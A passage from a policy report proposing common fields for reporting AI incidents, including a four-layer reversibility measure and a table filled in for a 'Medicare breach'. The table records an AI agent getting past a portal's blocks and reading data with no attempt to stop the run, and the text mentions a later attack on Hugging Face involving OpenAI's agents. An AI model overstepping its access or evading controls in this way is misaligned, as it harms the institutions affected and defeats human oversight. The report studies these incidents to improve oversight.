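Existing forms already collect much of this information. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's form records the exact product and version, the OECD's covers the setting and whether several AI systems interacted, and CSET proposes asking whether people can remedy the harm. The Commission also asks for an "end date" without specifying whether this means the day the harm stopped or the day someone fixed the system, which could be months apart after a loss of control.

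Reversibility needs the most care. Gomez and colleagues divide it into four layers: whether people can halt the harmful process, regain control of the AI system, restore its technical state, and restore society to its earlier condition. For each layer, they define D, from 0 to 1, as the share of the change that nobody can reverse. The first assessment uses the highest plausible value. For example, if a hospital expects its backups to recover 60% to 90% of its damaged records, D is between 0.1 and 0.4, and officials would start with 0.4. They can lower it once the hospital has tested the backups.

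D does not measure how much a loss matters, since a single lost photo also scores 1, so it has to appear alongside the harm. Gomez and colleagues also set D to 1 for the technical and social layers whenever nobody can regain control of the AI system, because they hold that restoration requires control. The Hugging Face attack is a counterexample, because the company restored its own servers without any control over OpenAI's agents. A record should assess each layer separately and add the people harmed, who have no clear place among the four layers.

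The table lists the fields that follow from these studies and fills them in for the Medicare breach.

| Field | What to record | Medicare breach, on the public facts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Each kind separately, as a range | No known injury or exposure of personal data |
| People affected | Number, including children and other vulnerable people | None known |
| Reversibility | The worst plausible case for the AI system, the people and infrastructure harmed, and society | Staff could delete the test file; nobody can take back what the agent read |
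| Control | Which measures people tried, and whether they worked | The portal's blocks failed; no recorded attempt to stop the run |
| Spread | Other systems and countries, and how fast | A failed attempt at another institute; no known copying |
| AI's role | Main cause or contributing factor, with a confidence level | Main cause, high confidence |
| Related incidents | Shared model, behaviour or setting | Hugging Face attack the following month |
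| Dates | Start, detection, end of harm and removal of the cause, each marked known, estimated or unknown | Began on 19 June; OpenAI had documented it by 12 August |
| Source and version | Who supplied the facts, who graded them and with which edition of the scale | Largely OpenAI's own account |

Nobody could complete every field in the first hour, so a first report could cover harm, reversibility, spread and confidence, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. The other fields could follow. Services Australia would have learned more from even this short report in June than it did before September.

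### Who could maintain it

The OECD is the most practical choice to maintain the vocabulary. It has already defined incidents and hazards, and in 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, which Sidhu and colleagues say is intended as a global benchmark. The framework does not oblige any government to report. China and India are not OECD members, so the OECD would need another way to involve two of the most important countries.

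In September 2026 the United States announced an AI incident channel with China, but did not announce an agreement on severity terms. The channel would suit urgent messages between the two governments, and a few numeric fields would be easier to translate than words such as "severe". It would be a poor place to maintain a vocabulary for other countries, because they would have no say in it.

The UK wants the G20 to agree a compact in 2027, but no government is bound by this plan. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, but it has no permanent staff to revise definitions or train raters. It could endorse a vocabulary that the OECD maintains, much as it endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's in 2019.

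The body that takes on this work will also need to know what each country can do, since an incident that one government can contain may overwhelm another. Under the International Health Regulations, 196 states report every year on 15 capacities for detecting and responding to disease. Gomez and colleagues found no equivalent for AI and proposed a standard template. Governments could begin filling one in now, before they have a compact or agree on a single severity level.
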